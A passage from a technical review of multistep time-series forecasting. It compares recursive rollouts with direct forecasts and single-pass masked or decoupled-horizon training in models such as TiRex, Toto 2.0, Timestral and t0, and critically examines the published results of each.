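Recursion uses data more efficiently if the one-step model has the right form. For the AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9, the true multiplier for a forecast eight steps ahead is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. With 100 observations, the usual large-sample formulas give a standard error of about 0.17 for recursion's estimate of this multiplier and about 0.22 for a direct regression of each value on the one eight steps earlier. The direct regression is less precise because each of its targets contains eight steps of noise. The variance of the direct estimate is 6% larger than recursion's at two steps and 72% larger at eight.

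The direct strategy is better protected against a wrong model. Suppose the true rule is

$$y_{t+1} = 0.3\, y_t + 0.5\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{t+1} ,$$

but the forecaster uses only the latest value. With plenty of data, the best one-step coefficient is 0.6, so recursion multiplies the latest value by $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to forecast two steps ahead. A direct regression finds that the best multiplier is 0.68.

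| Forecast of step 2 | Expected squared error, as a share of the series' variance |
|---|---|
| Recursion, one lag | 64% |
| Direct, one lag | 54% |
| Recursion, both lags | 52% |

The one-lag recursion is much worse because it assumes that today's value affects later values only through tomorrow's. With both lags, recursion gives the best possible forecast.

*A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) tested which effect matters more in practice, using linear models with one or two variables on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. Recursive forecasts were usually more accurate, especially when the models could use many lags, and their advantage grew with the horizon. Both patterns fit the examples above, since extra lags remove much of the misspecification and direct estimates become noisier at longer horizons.

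Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reached a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Recursive forecasts are more accurate when estimation error is the main problem, as in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts can be more accurate when the model misdescribes how the series evolves. Another version of their paper, *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, adds that neither approach is better in general.

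The samples in these studies were small, with at most 528 monthly values in each of the 170 series. More data reduces estimation error but doesn't correct the error from a model of the wrong form, so the results support recursion less strongly for a network trained on billions of values.

### Revising "high bias, low variance"

Textbook wisdom compresses all this into a rule: recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, and direct forecasts the reverse. In their 2025 paper on error decomposition, Green and colleagues trace the rule to work by Ben Taieb in 2014 and argue that it does not hold in general. They split the expected squared error of either strategy into three terms:

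$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MSE}] = \sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + G + EV .$$

The noise term is the error of the best possible forecast. The structural gap $G$, which corresponds to bias, is the additional error of the best model available to the strategy. The estimation variance $EV$ is the further error from fitting the model to limited data.

For linear models, Green and colleagues conclude that recursion and direct forecasting have the same structural gap. They prove it for two lags and two steps. Applying the one-step model $b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1}$ twice gives a two-step forecast with coefficients $b_1^2 + b_2$ and $b_1 b_2$. To match a direct model with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, the one-step model has to satisfy

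$$b_1^3 - c_1 b_1 + c_2 = 0 ,$$

and a cubic equation always has a real solution. Some one-step model therefore reproduces any direct two-step model.

But ordinary training does not optimize for that model. In the one-lag example, a coefficient of 0.82 would match the direct two-step forecast, because $0.82^2$ is about 0.68. One-step training instead gives 0.6, which is best for the next step but makes the two-step forecast worse. The equal gap describes what a recursive model can represent, so the classical worry about recursion still applies to a misspecified model trained one step ahead.

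With nonlinear models, the strategies differ even in what they can represent. Suppose the one-step model also has a product term, $b_3 y_t y_{t-1}$. Applying it twice gives

$$(b_1^2 + b_2)\, y_t + b_1 b_2\, y_{t-1} + b_3 (b_1 + b_2)\, y_t y_{t-1} + b_1 b_3\, y_t^2 + b_3^2\, y_t^2\, y_{t-1} .$$

A direct model of the same form has only the first three terms. The recursive forecast has two more, but its five coefficients depend on only three parameters, so they can't all vary independently. Either strategy can be more accurate, depending on the series.

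Green and colleagues also derive how recursion changes the variance. To a first approximation,

$$EV_{\text{rec}}(h) \approx T_h \cdot EV_1 ,$$

where $EV_1$ is the estimation variance at one step and $T_h$ measures how strongly a small change in the one-step parameters changes the $h$-step forecast. For AR(1), $T_h = (h \phi^{h-1})^2$, which is about 15 at step 8 when $\phi = 0.9$. Recursion still has the lower variance there, because the direct estimate's variance is about 25 times the one-step value. For other models the order can reverse.

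In simulations with two lags, the formula matched the measured variance almost perfectly when the observations were nearly exact. It broke down when measurement noise dominated, because that noise biases the estimated coefficients. Noise in the process itself favored recursion, while measurement noise favored the direct strategy. For example, if sensor noise makes up a fifth of the AR(1) series' observed variance, a one-lag regression estimates the coefficient as 0.72 instead of 0.9. Eight steps ahead, recursion then multiplies the latest reading by 0.07, although the best multiplier is 0.34.

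Green and colleagues ran their test on real data with ETTm1, one of the transformer-temperature datasets. They trained small networks to forecast two steps ahead from 50 lags, with 50 random seeds. The recursive networks had lower average error and higher variance than the direct ones, the opposite of the rule. However, each network had only two hidden units, a deliberate bottleneck, and recursion applies the network twice, which makes it a more flexible function. The result shows that the rule can fail, but it is weak evidence about large networks or forecasts of several hundred steps.

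### Rollouts against direct forecasts in neural networks

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, compared the strategies at more realistic lengths. They took two neural forecasters, TimeMixer and TimesNet, and gave each 96 steps of context. The direct version was a separate model for each horizon of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The rollout reused one 96-step model. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over the four horizons:

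| Dataset | Forecaster | Direct | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | TimeMixer | 0.449 | 0.436 |
| ETTh1 | TimesNet | 0.488 | 0.472 |
| Weather | TimeMixer | 0.2445 | 0.2446 |
| Weather | TimesNet | 0.263 | 0.270 |
| Traffic | TimeMixer | 0.504 | 0.549 |
| Traffic | TimesNet | 0.761 | 0.701 |

The rollout matched or beat the direct forecast in 7 of 12 cases when mean absolute error is counted as well. The two measures usually agree, so this amounts to three wins, two losses and a near tie for the rollout. The averages also understate the differences because they include the 96-step forecasts, which the rollout makes in a single round without feeding any predictions back. Even so, feeding predictions back clearly did not ruin the forecasts.

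In the same paper, TimeMixer's error on ETTh1 was up to 28.8% higher when the model's own predictions served as input than when the true values did. Nguyen and colleagues present this as error accumulation, but any comparison with a run on true inputs mixes the harm from wrong inputs with the advantage of newer information. In a 720-step forecast, the run on true values predicts the last block from observations that end at most 96 steps before it, while the rollout's last observation is more than 600 steps old. TimeMixer's rollout on ETTh1 was 3% better than the direct forecast, which has the same information.

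### How far ahead to train

Training can roll a recursive model out for several steps and score them all, instead of scoring only the first. In the one-lag example, training on the second step alone would move the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.82. The error at step 2 would fall from 64% to 54% of the variance, but the error at step 1 would rise from 64% to 69%. A misspecified model has to balance accuracy at near steps against accuracy at far ones, and the training horizon determines that balance.

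In *Temporal Horizons in Forecasting*, Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) study this choice for autoregressive models of dynamical systems. They prove that parameters minimizing the loss over a long rollout also forecast well over short ones, while parameters minimizing a short-horizon loss do worse at long range. This favors long training horizons, but they also prove that the loss becomes harder to minimize as the horizon grows.

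Aceituno and colleagues measure difficulty by roughness, the number of peaks and valleys in the loss along a straight line between two sets of parameters. A long rollout reacts strongly to small changes in the parameters, so the loss changes faster along the line as the horizon grows. Because the loss has a maximum possible value, it must repeatedly turn back instead of continuing to climb. To check this, they trained a model on one-step forecasts, took two versions from late in training and found that the number of turning points between them rose with the horizon. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* proves that the loss surface becomes a fractal as the horizon goes to infinity. Training may therefore be unable to find the best parameters for long forecasts, even if they exist.

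Direct networks have a related problem. Ma, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *To See Far, Look Close*, trained versions of eight forecasters to predict 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps at once, all from 720 steps of context. A 720-step forecast contains a 96-step forecast, so the longest model could serve for both. They also extended the shorter models to the longer horizons with the block-by-block recursion defined above, which they call evolutionary forecasting. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the forecasters.

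| Dataset | Forecaster | First 96 steps, trained for 96 | First 96 steps, trained for 720 | All 720 steps, rollout of the 96-step model | All 720 steps, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | DLinear | 0.404 | 0.411 | 0.481 | 0.488 |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST | 0.405 | 0.479 | 0.455 | 0.521 |
| ETTh1 | iTransformer | 0.392 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.553 |
| ETTh1 | TimeMixer | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.489 | 0.548 |
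| Weather | DLinear | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.317 | 0.316 |
| Weather | PatchTST | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Weather | iTransformer | 0.174 | 0.177 | 0.382 | 0.352 |
| Weather | TimeMixer | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.334 | 0.313 |

On the first 96 steps, the model trained for 96 steps beat the long direct model in every row of the table, by as much as 21% for iTransformer on ETTh1. Over the full 720 steps, the result depended on the dataset. Rolling out the short model beat the long direct model for all eight forecasters on ETTh1, but the direct model did better in all four rows for Weather.

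Ma and colleagues attribute the poor early forecasts to conflicts within the training signal. They split the 720 steps into four segments and computed each segment's gradient, the direction in which its errors push the parameters. These gradients were mostly close to perpendicular and sometimes opposed. The gradient of the whole loss was most aligned with the last segment's gradient and least aligned with the first's, so distant steps dominated training.

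Part of that dominance comes from length, since the last segment has 384 of the 720 steps and the first has 96. The table gives some independent support for the explanation. DLinear, a linear model, has separate weights for each output step, so fitting one step cannot change the weights for another. It lost almost nothing on the first 96 steps. PatchTST and iTransformer pass every step through shared layers, and they lost the most on ETTh1. If the explanation is right, giving the near steps more weight in the loss might fix much of the problem without feedback.

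The paper's wording overstates its broader case against direct forecasting. Models trained for exactly the horizon under test were best in 23.2% of cases on ETTh1 and 30% on Weather. With four training lengths to choose from, a length with no special advantage would be best about a quarter of the time. Matching the training horizon to the test horizon thus brought no clear benefit, but these results don't show that it did harm.

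Ma and colleagues also report that one well-chosen model, rolled out as needed, beats separately trained direct models with the same context in more than 80% of comparisons on every dataset. They count ties as wins for the rollout. One comparison in four is a guaranteed tie, because the test horizon equals the chosen model's output length and the two models are the same.

Their results also show that feeding predictions back in becomes risky when the context is short. With only 96 steps of context, direct models sometimes did best on the traffic and influenza datasets. A model that predicts 96 steps at a time from a 96-step context has only its own predictions as input from the second round on, whereas a 720-step context retains some real observations for much longer. Pretrained decoders usually have long contexts, so they are less exposed to this problem.

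### Training on the model's own predictions

Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling in 2015 for recurrent networks that generate sequences. At each step of training, the program chooses at random whether the next input is the true value or the model's own prediction. At first it almost always uses the true value, and it uses predictions more often as the model improves. In the three small tests described earlier, the method clearly reduced late errors on only one series, by 11 to 13%.

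This may be because the method keeps the true next value as the training target even when the predicted inputs have diverged from the true series. If the model predicted the evening peak an hour late, it is trained to jump back to the correct timing, though its input contains no information about what that timing is.

Scoring a complete rollout goes further. The program lets the model forecast several rounds during training, adds up the errors and sends the gradient back through all the rounds, so the first prediction also learns from its effect on later ones. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *AROpt*, add two weights to such a loss. With $e_k$ as the mean squared error of round $k$, the loss over $n$ rounds is

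$$\ell = e_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \gamma^k \Big[ (1-\beta)\, e_{k+1} + \beta\, \big| e_{k+1} - e_k \big| \Big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5,\ \beta = 0.1 ,$$

where training treats the $e_k$ inside the absolute value as a constant. The factor $\gamma^k$ halves the weight of each successive round, so the eighth counts 1/128 as much as the first. The absolute value is a penalty for errors that shrink. If a round is less accurate than the one before, its gradient keeps its full weight within the brackets, and if it is more accurate, the weight drops to 0.8.

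Li and colleagues reason that errors should grow during a rollout, so an accurate round after an inaccurate one suggests inconsistency. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a quiet week can follow a turbulent one and be easier to forecast. The penalty is mild, though, and most of the method is an ordinary rolled-out loss that gives more weight to early rounds.

They tested it on iTransformer and three relatives, each with 96 steps of context. The table compares an eight-round rollout covering 768 steps with the published error of a direct 720-step model. Each cell gives the rollout's error first and the direct model's second, and lower is better.

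| Forecaster | Electricity | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.238 / 0.225 | 0.496 / 0.467 | 0.338 / 0.358 |
| iInformer | 0.229 / 0.255 | 0.502 / 0.713 | 0.322 / 0.377 |
| iFlowformer | 0.263 / 0.255 | 0.475 / 0.572 | 0.333 / 0.363 |
| iFlashformer | 0.257 / 0.251 | 0.448 / 0.524 | 0.333 / 0.359 |

The rollout had the lower error in 8 of the 12 comparisons, despite having to forecast 48 more steps. But the direct figures come from the iTransformer paper, and Li and colleagues did not retrain those models. The 720-step models that they trained with their own loss, and used without feeding forecasts back in, did better still. For iInformer on electricity, the error was 0.203, compared with 0.229 for the rollout and 0.255 for the published model. Overall, they rank long models trained with AROpt first, rollouts of short models trained with AROpt second, and ordinary long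 models third.

The new loss also improved 96-step forecasts, with iInformer's error on electricity falling from 0.190 to 0.131. These forecasts involve no feedback, so less error accumulation cannot explain the gain. It must come from something else in the training, perhaps the additional future values that each example supplies, or from differences between the new runs and the published ones. The method was unreliable on older designs. For example, Flowformer's error on 96-step weather forecasts rose from 0.182 to 0.505.

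Training with more rounds takes longer and uses more memory. On the weather data, going from one round to eight raised the time per pass over the data from 3.6 to 25.7 seconds and peak memory from 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes. Increases like these are trivial for a small model but a serious problem for a large one.

### Correcting the predictions

Retraining is not always possible, so other methods adjust the forecaster's output without changing the forecaster itself. Zhang and colleagues, whose stability bound appeared earlier, built such a method for a frozen language model that forecasts patch by patch. It borrows from control engineering, where a controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back.

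Their method, F-LLM, adds an estimator, a single linear layer that predicts the error of the next patch from the errors of earlier ones. The program adds this estimate to the patch and puts the corrected patch into the context, so later rounds build on it. Zhang and colleagues first train the layers that translate between numbers and the language model, with a penalty that keeps the output from reacting too strongly to small changes. They then freeze those layers and train the estimator on the errors that remain.

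Unlike a controller such as a thermostat, which keeps measuring the room's temperature, the estimator receives no measurements after the forecast origin and must rely on its own earlier guesses. The proof that errors stay bounded assumes that the correction responds to the true previous error, so it does not strictly cover the method as used. The estimator can still learn systematic tendencies, such as forecasts that run low after a certain pattern of errors.

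Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the full system with the frozen language model without the correction. The table gives the reduction in mean squared error.

| Dataset | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Weather | 4.8% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Electricity | 17.6% | 13.7% | 13.8% | 14.7% |

These gains are useful, and the correction adds less than 5% to the running time. But the gains hardly change with the horizon, and a method that mainly stopped errors from accumulating should help more at 720 steps than at 96. It looks more as if the correction removes a constant bias, which would also help a direct forecaster.

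Nguyen and colleagues proposed UEC-STD, a corrector that works with any forecaster. After the forecaster completes its rollout, a small network takes each block of the forecast together with the window before it. The network uses a 25-step moving average to split the block into a smooth trend and a remainder, treated as the seasonal part, and predicts a correction for each. The method then adds a fraction of these corrections, usually between a tenth and a half, to the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues choose the fraction on a mixture of data that the forecaster saw in training and data that it did not, because tuning on unseen data alone made the corrections too strong. The corrected values never go back into the forecaster, so its errors still affect its later predictions during the rollout.

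They trained the corrector on the forecaster's errors on data it had not seen in training, because its errors on the training data would be misleadingly small. Training the corrector took about a minute for a forecaster that had taken ten minutes to train. Across four forecasters and seven standard datasets, the mean squared error fell by 2.3% on average and the mean absolute error by 0.9%. On three series from the Monash archive, the mean squared error fell by 10%, mostly because of a 21% drop on daily US births.

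Here the gains depend on the horizon. With TimeMixer on ETTm1, the correction made 96-step forecasts slightly worse but helped more as the horizon lengthened, as one would expect if it repairs rollout errors. On ETTh1 the benefit peaked at 336 steps. Some long rollouts on the traffic data were nearly flat, and the corrector restored much of their daily variation.

Nguyen and colleagues dropped the direct forecasts from their later experiments to save computation, but their figures for TimeMixer allow a comparison:

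| Dataset | Direct | Rollout | Corrected rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.449 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Weather | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.239 |
| Traffic | 0.504 | 0.549 | 0.543 |

The corrected rollout was the best of the three on ETTh1 and Weather, but nobody applied the corrector to the direct forecasts, which might also have improved. On Traffic, where the rollout was clearly worse than the direct forecast, the correction closed only about an eighth of the gap.

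## Forecasting the whole horizon in one pass

Scheduled sampling, rolled-out losses and correctors all keep the rollout and try to limit the errors it causes. Since 2025, most leading causal decoders have instead learned to predict many patches ahead from observed data, so they can forecast about a thousand steps without feeding their predictions back in. Most are trained to do this with *contiguous patch masking*, which hides runs of consecutive patches from the input but still scores the network's predictions of them.

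### Six patches, two of them hidden

For example, a training series might have six patches of 32 hours, with patches 3 and 4 hidden. The network receives zeros in place of their 64 values, and the mask marks them as missing, as if the meter had failed. The training target keeps the true values. The output at each position still forecasts the next patch, as in ordinary next-patch training.

| Position | Input patch | Output forecasts | Observed patches it can use | Patches ahead |
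|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | observed | patch 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | observed | patch 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | hidden | patch 4 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | hidden | patch 5 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 5 | observed | patch 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 1 |

Position 6 has no target because the series ends there. The last column counts from the latest patch the network could observe. Position 2 forecasts one patch ahead without any masking. Each hidden patch after it moves the target one patch further away and adds no new information. A run of two hidden patches therefore trains forecasts up to three patches ahead, and a run of $r$ up to $r+1$.

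To make a forecast, the program appends blank patches to the context. A 1,024-hour forecast needs 32 patches. The output at the last observed patch gives the first, and the outputs at 31 blank patches give the rest, all in one run of the network. Later blanks can use the internal vectors of earlier ones, but no predicted value enters the input.

Encoders and causal decoders need the hidden patches to be consecutive for different reasons. An encoder can look in both directions, so it can fill in a single hidden patch by interpolating between its neighbors, which teaches it little about forecasting. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* gives this as the reason for hiding long runs. A causal decoder can't interpolate because it never has access to later patches. It needs consecutive hidden patches because the length of the run sets how far ahead it has to predict.

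### From TiRex to TimesFM-3

*TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025), from the Austrian company NXAI, introduced the method. For each training series, the program draws a block length of one to five patches and a hiding probability between 0 and 25%. It cuts the series into blocks of that length and hides each block with that probability. Neighboring blocks can both be hidden, so some hidden runs are longer than five patches. On average, about an eighth of the data is hidden.

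TiRex is a causal model with 35 million parameters, built on xLSTM, a modern recurrent network, instead of a transformer. Auer and colleagues objected to rollouts mainly because feeding back the mean or median discards the uncertainty of earlier rounds. They instead treat future values as missing data, so the network's memory can carry that uncertainty across the horizon.

They tested masking by training versions of TiRex that differed in how they learned to forecast several patches. The table gives errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast on the 81 GIFT-Eval tasks that did not overlap with the training data.

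| Version | CRPS, long horizons | CRPS, short horizons | MASE, long horizons | MASE, short horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous patch masking, single pass | 0.325 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| Hidden stretch always at the end, single pass | 0.335 | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.718 |
| Next-patch training, rollout | 0.370 | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.719 |
| Masking and single pass, but with a transformer | 0.342 | 0.461 | 0.472 | 0.702 |

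Removing masking raised the long-horizon CRPS by 14%, while it varied by only about 1% between six training runs of the full model. Masking mattered more than the choice of network, since a transformer with masking scored only 5% worse. Varying the position of the hidden stretch also helped, mostly on short horizons.

The 14% is an upper limit on the harm from feedback because the rollout version differs from TiRex in its training as well. It feeds back its predictions every 32 steps, and it never trained on any target more than one patch away. The improvement on short horizons, where there are few rounds of feedback, suggests that training on more distant targets helps somewhat. On a second benchmark with mostly short horizons, the two versions were equally accurate.

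Datadog adopted the method in Toto 2.0, which appeared in June 2026. Khwaja and colleagues describe the patch-by-patch rollout of Toto 1.0 as slow, and as fragile because errors can compound from one round to the next. They used an automated search to choose the training settings, which resulted in hidden runs of up to 16 patches and a hiding probability of up to 40%, compared with 5 patches and 25% for TiRex. They take this as a sign that their network can handle longer gaps than TiRex can.

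Masking also saves more time in a transformer than in a recurrent network, which has to step through the blank patches one after another even though it feeds back no predictions. A transformer computes them all in parallel. Toto 1.0 needed up to 16 rounds to forecast 1,024 steps, while Toto 2.0 needs one. The version of Toto 2.0 with 313 million parameters runs about as fast as Chronos-2, which has 120 million.

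Google followed with TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. Jain and Sen say it forecasts several related series together in a single forward pass. The original TimesFM predicted 128 steps for every 32 it read. According to Meyer and colleagues, the new model's output patches are also longer than the distance between them, and it blends the forecasts where they overlap. Most time steps therefore get a forecast from more than one position, which should smooth the jumps that can occur between patches.

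### Blank inputs can cause drift too

A forecast can lose its shape over a long horizon even if the model never takes its own predictions as input. In *HART*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models that differed only in their core layers. One used RWKV-7, a recurrent network that is also a strong language model, another used attention, and the third, HART, alternated the two. All three forecast from blank patches in a single pass. On a synthetic signal, the swings in RWKV-7's forecast shrank toward the mean across the horizon. TiRex's forecast shrank in a similar way, but the transformer's did not.

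Lin and colleagues think the recurrent memory fades. At each patch, RWKV-7 transforms its old memory and writes something new into it. During the forecast there are no new observations, so the network may write too little to replace what it loses. They checked this on 4,096 synthetic series, each with 16,384 steps of history and a 1,024-step horizon. In 11 of the 12 layers, the new writes were smaller over the horizon than over the history, by 40% in one layer. The matrices that carry the old memory forward were about the same size in both. These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, because two matrices of equal size can preserve different parts of the memory. The analysis covers only RWKV-7, and the cause of the similar collapse in TiRex remains untested.

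On real data, the problem is mild. The hybrid model's MASE was 2% lower than the pure recurrent model's on the long GIFT-Eval tasks and 4% lower on the long tasks of TIME, a newer benchmark. Attention probably helps because every blank patch can use the observed history directly, however far into the horizon the patch is.

A flat long-range forecast is therefore no proof of error accumulation, since a network that handles blank inputs badly can produce one too.

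### Predicting far ahead without hiding the data

Hiding a patch from one forecast also hides it from all later ones. In the six-patch example, the forecast of patch 6 can use patches 1, 2 and 5 but not patches 3 and 4, although the training data contains both. This makes the context worse but doesn't reduce the number of scored predictions, because the network also forecasts from hidden positions.

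The problem grows with the horizon. To train a forecast 32 patches ahead, the program has to hide 31 patches in a row, which in hourly data is more than 41 days. Every later forecast in that series then has this gap in its history. Training on more long-range forecasts therefore creates more gaps, and the model learns to forecast from histories with more gaps than it will usually receive.

Timestral, a model family Mistral released in October 2026, removes this trade-off with a method called *Decoupled Horizon Forecasting*. According to Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), masking has two faults. It loses context, and it makes the patches to be forecast look the same to the network as missing data.

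*Timestral* describes the fix, which gives most patches two tokens during training. A *context token* holds the observed values, and a *prediction token* marks the place where the network has to produce a forecast. All prediction tokens start as copies of one learned vector, and only their position distinguishes them. On the six-patch series, training could go like this:

1. The program creates context tokens for all six patches and hides none of them.
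2. It divides patches 2 to 6 into forecast blocks of random length, for example patch 2, then patches 3 to 5, then patch 6.
3. Each prediction token attends to the context tokens before its block, to earlier prediction tokens in the same block, and to itself.
4. Context tokens attend only to themselves and earlier context tokens, never to prediction tokens.
5. The program scores the forecasts made at the prediction tokens.

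The network then forecasts patches 3, 4 and 5 from patches 1 and 2, at distances of one, two and three, as it does with masking. But it forecasts patch 6 from all five patches before it. Because the context tokens ignore the prediction tokens, the network computes the context once and reuses it for all the blocks.

The distribution of block lengths now controls how often the network is trained on each forecast distance, without affecting the context. Missing data is handled separately: the program can hide irregular gaps of any length to imitate real outages, and the network can distinguish a gap in the past from a step that it has to forecast. This method uses about twice as many tokens in training. When the model is in use, a single block of up to 32 prediction tokens follows the context, so a forecast of 1,024 steps takes one pass.

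Early forecast errors can still have a small effect on later values through the scaling. Timestral converts each forecast patch back to real units with the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the end of the previous patch. Within the horizon, it uses predicted medians in place of the unknown values, so if the median for the first day is too high, the level of every later day shifts up a little. By the end of a 1,024-step forecast, predictions make up at most 11% of the values behind these statistics with 8,192 observed steps, but two thirds with 512. t0 avoids this feedback by fixing its statistics at the forecast origin.

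Timestral's largest version leads three public benchmarks, but its rivals used different training data and recipes, so the ranking doesn't measure how much the separate tokens contribute. Measuring that would require comparing two versions of Timestral that differ only in whether they use separate tokens.

### Block decoding beyond the limit

A single pass works only up to a certain distance, so for longer horizons the models go back to a rollout with much larger steps, which Khwaja and colleagues call *block decoding*. The model forecasts a block of many patches at once, the program adds the median forecast to the context and marks it as observed, and the model then forecasts the next block. Timestral does the same, while t0 uses its five quantile paths instead of the median.

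| Model | Longest run drawn in training | Single-pass limit | What it feeds back beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | 16 hidden patches (512 steps) | about 768 steps | median |
| t0 | 16 hidden patches (512 steps) | 1,024 steps | five quantile paths |
| Timestral | forecast block of 32 patches (1,024 steps) | 1,024 steps | median |

Toto 2.0 and t0 thus forecast longer runs in one pass than they did in training. Khwaja and colleagues arrived at 768 steps by checking where single-pass forecasts of synthetic signals stayed stable, so the figure may differ for real series. TiRex's successor was also trained for longer horizons, in a short final phase with a context of 8,192 steps and a horizon of 512 (*TiRex-2*, 2026).

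Khwaja and colleagues tested block decoding over long horizons on sums of sine waves. Their published example combines cycles of 500, 100 and 20 steps. They ran all five sizes of Toto 2.0 at horizons of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 steps, and compared them with Toto 1.0 and Chronos-2. Toto 2.0 was trained on series of 4,096 steps, so the longest forecast was twice the length of its training series.

| Model | Behavior as the horizon grew |
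|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 4 million parameters | caught short-range patterns, then became flat or noisy |
| Toto 2.0, 22 million | held longer, but had degraded at 4,096 steps |
| Toto 2.0, 313 million | stable at 4,096 steps, lost structure beyond |
| Toto 2.0, 1 billion | kept the pattern at all three horizons |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion | kept the pattern, more accurately |
| Toto 1.0 and Chronos-2 | lost the pattern well before the 1-billion model |

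All five sizes of Toto 2.0 used the same decoding method, but their forecasts at 8,192 steps ranged from collapsed to good. A forecast of that length, made in blocks of 768 steps, feeds predictions back into the model ten times, and the largest models still forecast well. The harm from feedback therefore depends heavily on how accurate each block is.

The signals contain no noise, so all of the error comes from the models. Some of it may be timing drift unrelated to feedback, and the test can't separate that drift from error caused by feedback. If a model misjudged the length of the 20-step cycle by 0.1%, its forecast would be about eight steps early or late after 8,192 steps, whether it was made in a single pass or a rollout.

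Khwaja and colleagues call the experiment illustrative and say that even the largest model lost some structure at 8,192 steps, where a seasonal model fitted to the series would have continued it cleanly. They measured agreement by correlation, which does not detect errors in the height of the waves. A forecast with waves half as tall as the real ones can still correlate perfectly. Regular sine waves are also among the easiest signals to continue, whereas the rhythm and level of real series change.

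### Rollout, single pass and fresh data over 3,072 steps

Meyer and colleagues compared a rollout and a single pass using the same trained network, which makes their test more informative about feedback. They used t0-alpha, the version of t0 with 102 million parameters, and gave it 8,192 steps of context and a horizon of 3,072 steps. The data came from seven GIFT-Eval datasets with long enough series:

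- road traffic in Seattle and metrics from a business's computer systems, every 5 minutes
- solar power and weather, every 10 minutes
- electricity use and two sets of transformer temperatures, every 15 minutes

They took at most 32 series from each, 138 in all. The horizon was 11 days for the 5-minute series and 32 days for the 15-minute ones.

Three of the methods used only the data available at the forecast origin. The first was a rollout in three blocks of 1,024 steps, with five quantile paths. The second was the same rollout with only the median fed back. The third was a single pass over all 3,072 steps, three times the model's normal limit.

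Meyer and colleagues compared everything with a *baseline* that had information the three methods lacked. The baseline also forecast in three blocks of 1,024 steps, but before each block they gave the model the true values up to that point. To forecast steps 1,025 to 2,048, for example, it used what actually happened in steps 1 to 1,024. A user could get these forecasts by making a new one every 1,024 steps, or every 4 to 11 days, but not by forecasting the whole horizon from a single origin. In a fifth run, the model received the true values before every 32-step patch.

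Meyer and colleagues computed the CRPS in windows of 256 steps and averaged it over the seven datasets. The running-time comparison includes only the three methods that could be used in practice.

| Method | New observations during the horizon | CRPS, baseline = 1 | Running time, single pass = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch at a time from true values | every 32 steps | 0.54 | |
| Baseline | every 1,024 steps | 1 | |
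| Rollout with quantile paths | none | 1.31 | 14 |
| Single pass over 3,072 steps | none | 1.32 | 1 |
| Rollout with the median | none | about 1.38 | 2.4 |

The figure for the median rollout follows from the 4.8% average advantage of the quantile paths. All methods share the first 1,024 steps, so their results there are identical.

The single pass feeds back no predictions, yet it scored 1.32, so the quantile rollout's score of 1.31 doesn't mean that feedback added 31% to the error. Both methods lack the new data. The quantile rollout did 1% better than the single pass and the median rollout about 4% worse, and these small differences are the test's only direct evidence about error accumulation.

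The way the error changed over time supports this reading. Both rollouts did worst relative to the baseline in steps 2,049 to 2,304, just after the baseline received new observations for the second time. Their CRPS in that window was 1.6 to 1.8 times the baseline's, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 times over the last 1,024 steps as a whole. If feedback were the main cause, the ratio should have kept rising toward the end of the horizon instead of peaking just after the baseline received new observations.

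The single pass is the obvious default, since the quantile paths took 14 times as long and were only better over the last 1,024 steps, where they led by 3%. The median rollout was both slower and less accurate than the single pass. A grid operator who can issue a new forecast as readings arrive gains far more from doing that than from choosing among the three methods.

These numbers are weaker evidence about feedback in general than they appear, for three reasons. First, the single pass was probably not as good as a direct forecast can be, because it had to fill 96 patches at once and t0 had trained on runs of at most 16 hidden patches. A model trained to forecast 3,072 steps directly might beat both the single pass and the rollout, in which case part of the rollout's error would come from feedback after all.

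The second is the number of feedback rounds. With blocks of 1,024 steps, t0 fed its predictions back only twice. Over the same horizon, a plain next-patch decoder would do so 95 times, and the first Chronos, which predicts one step at a time, 3,071 times. The near tie shows that two rounds of feedback are harmless for this model, which supports block decoding. It doesn't show that the dozens or thousands of rounds in older models were harmless.

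Third, the data cover a narrow range. All seven datasets have readings every 5 to 15 minutes, and most have a daily cycle that repeats 28 to 85 times in the context. Monthly sales or yearly economic figures have short histories and often a trend, so a rollout may behave differently on them. The rollout with quantile paths beat the single pass on four of the seven datasets and did worse on the other three. The comparison also used only one model.

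A second comparison within one network points the same way. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *FlexCast*, trained an encoder to fill in hidden stretches of varying length and position, and then ran it in three ways:

- in a single pass
- from left to right, feeding each block of predictions back
- in order of confidence, where the model keeps the patches with the narrowest predicted ranges and forecasts the others again

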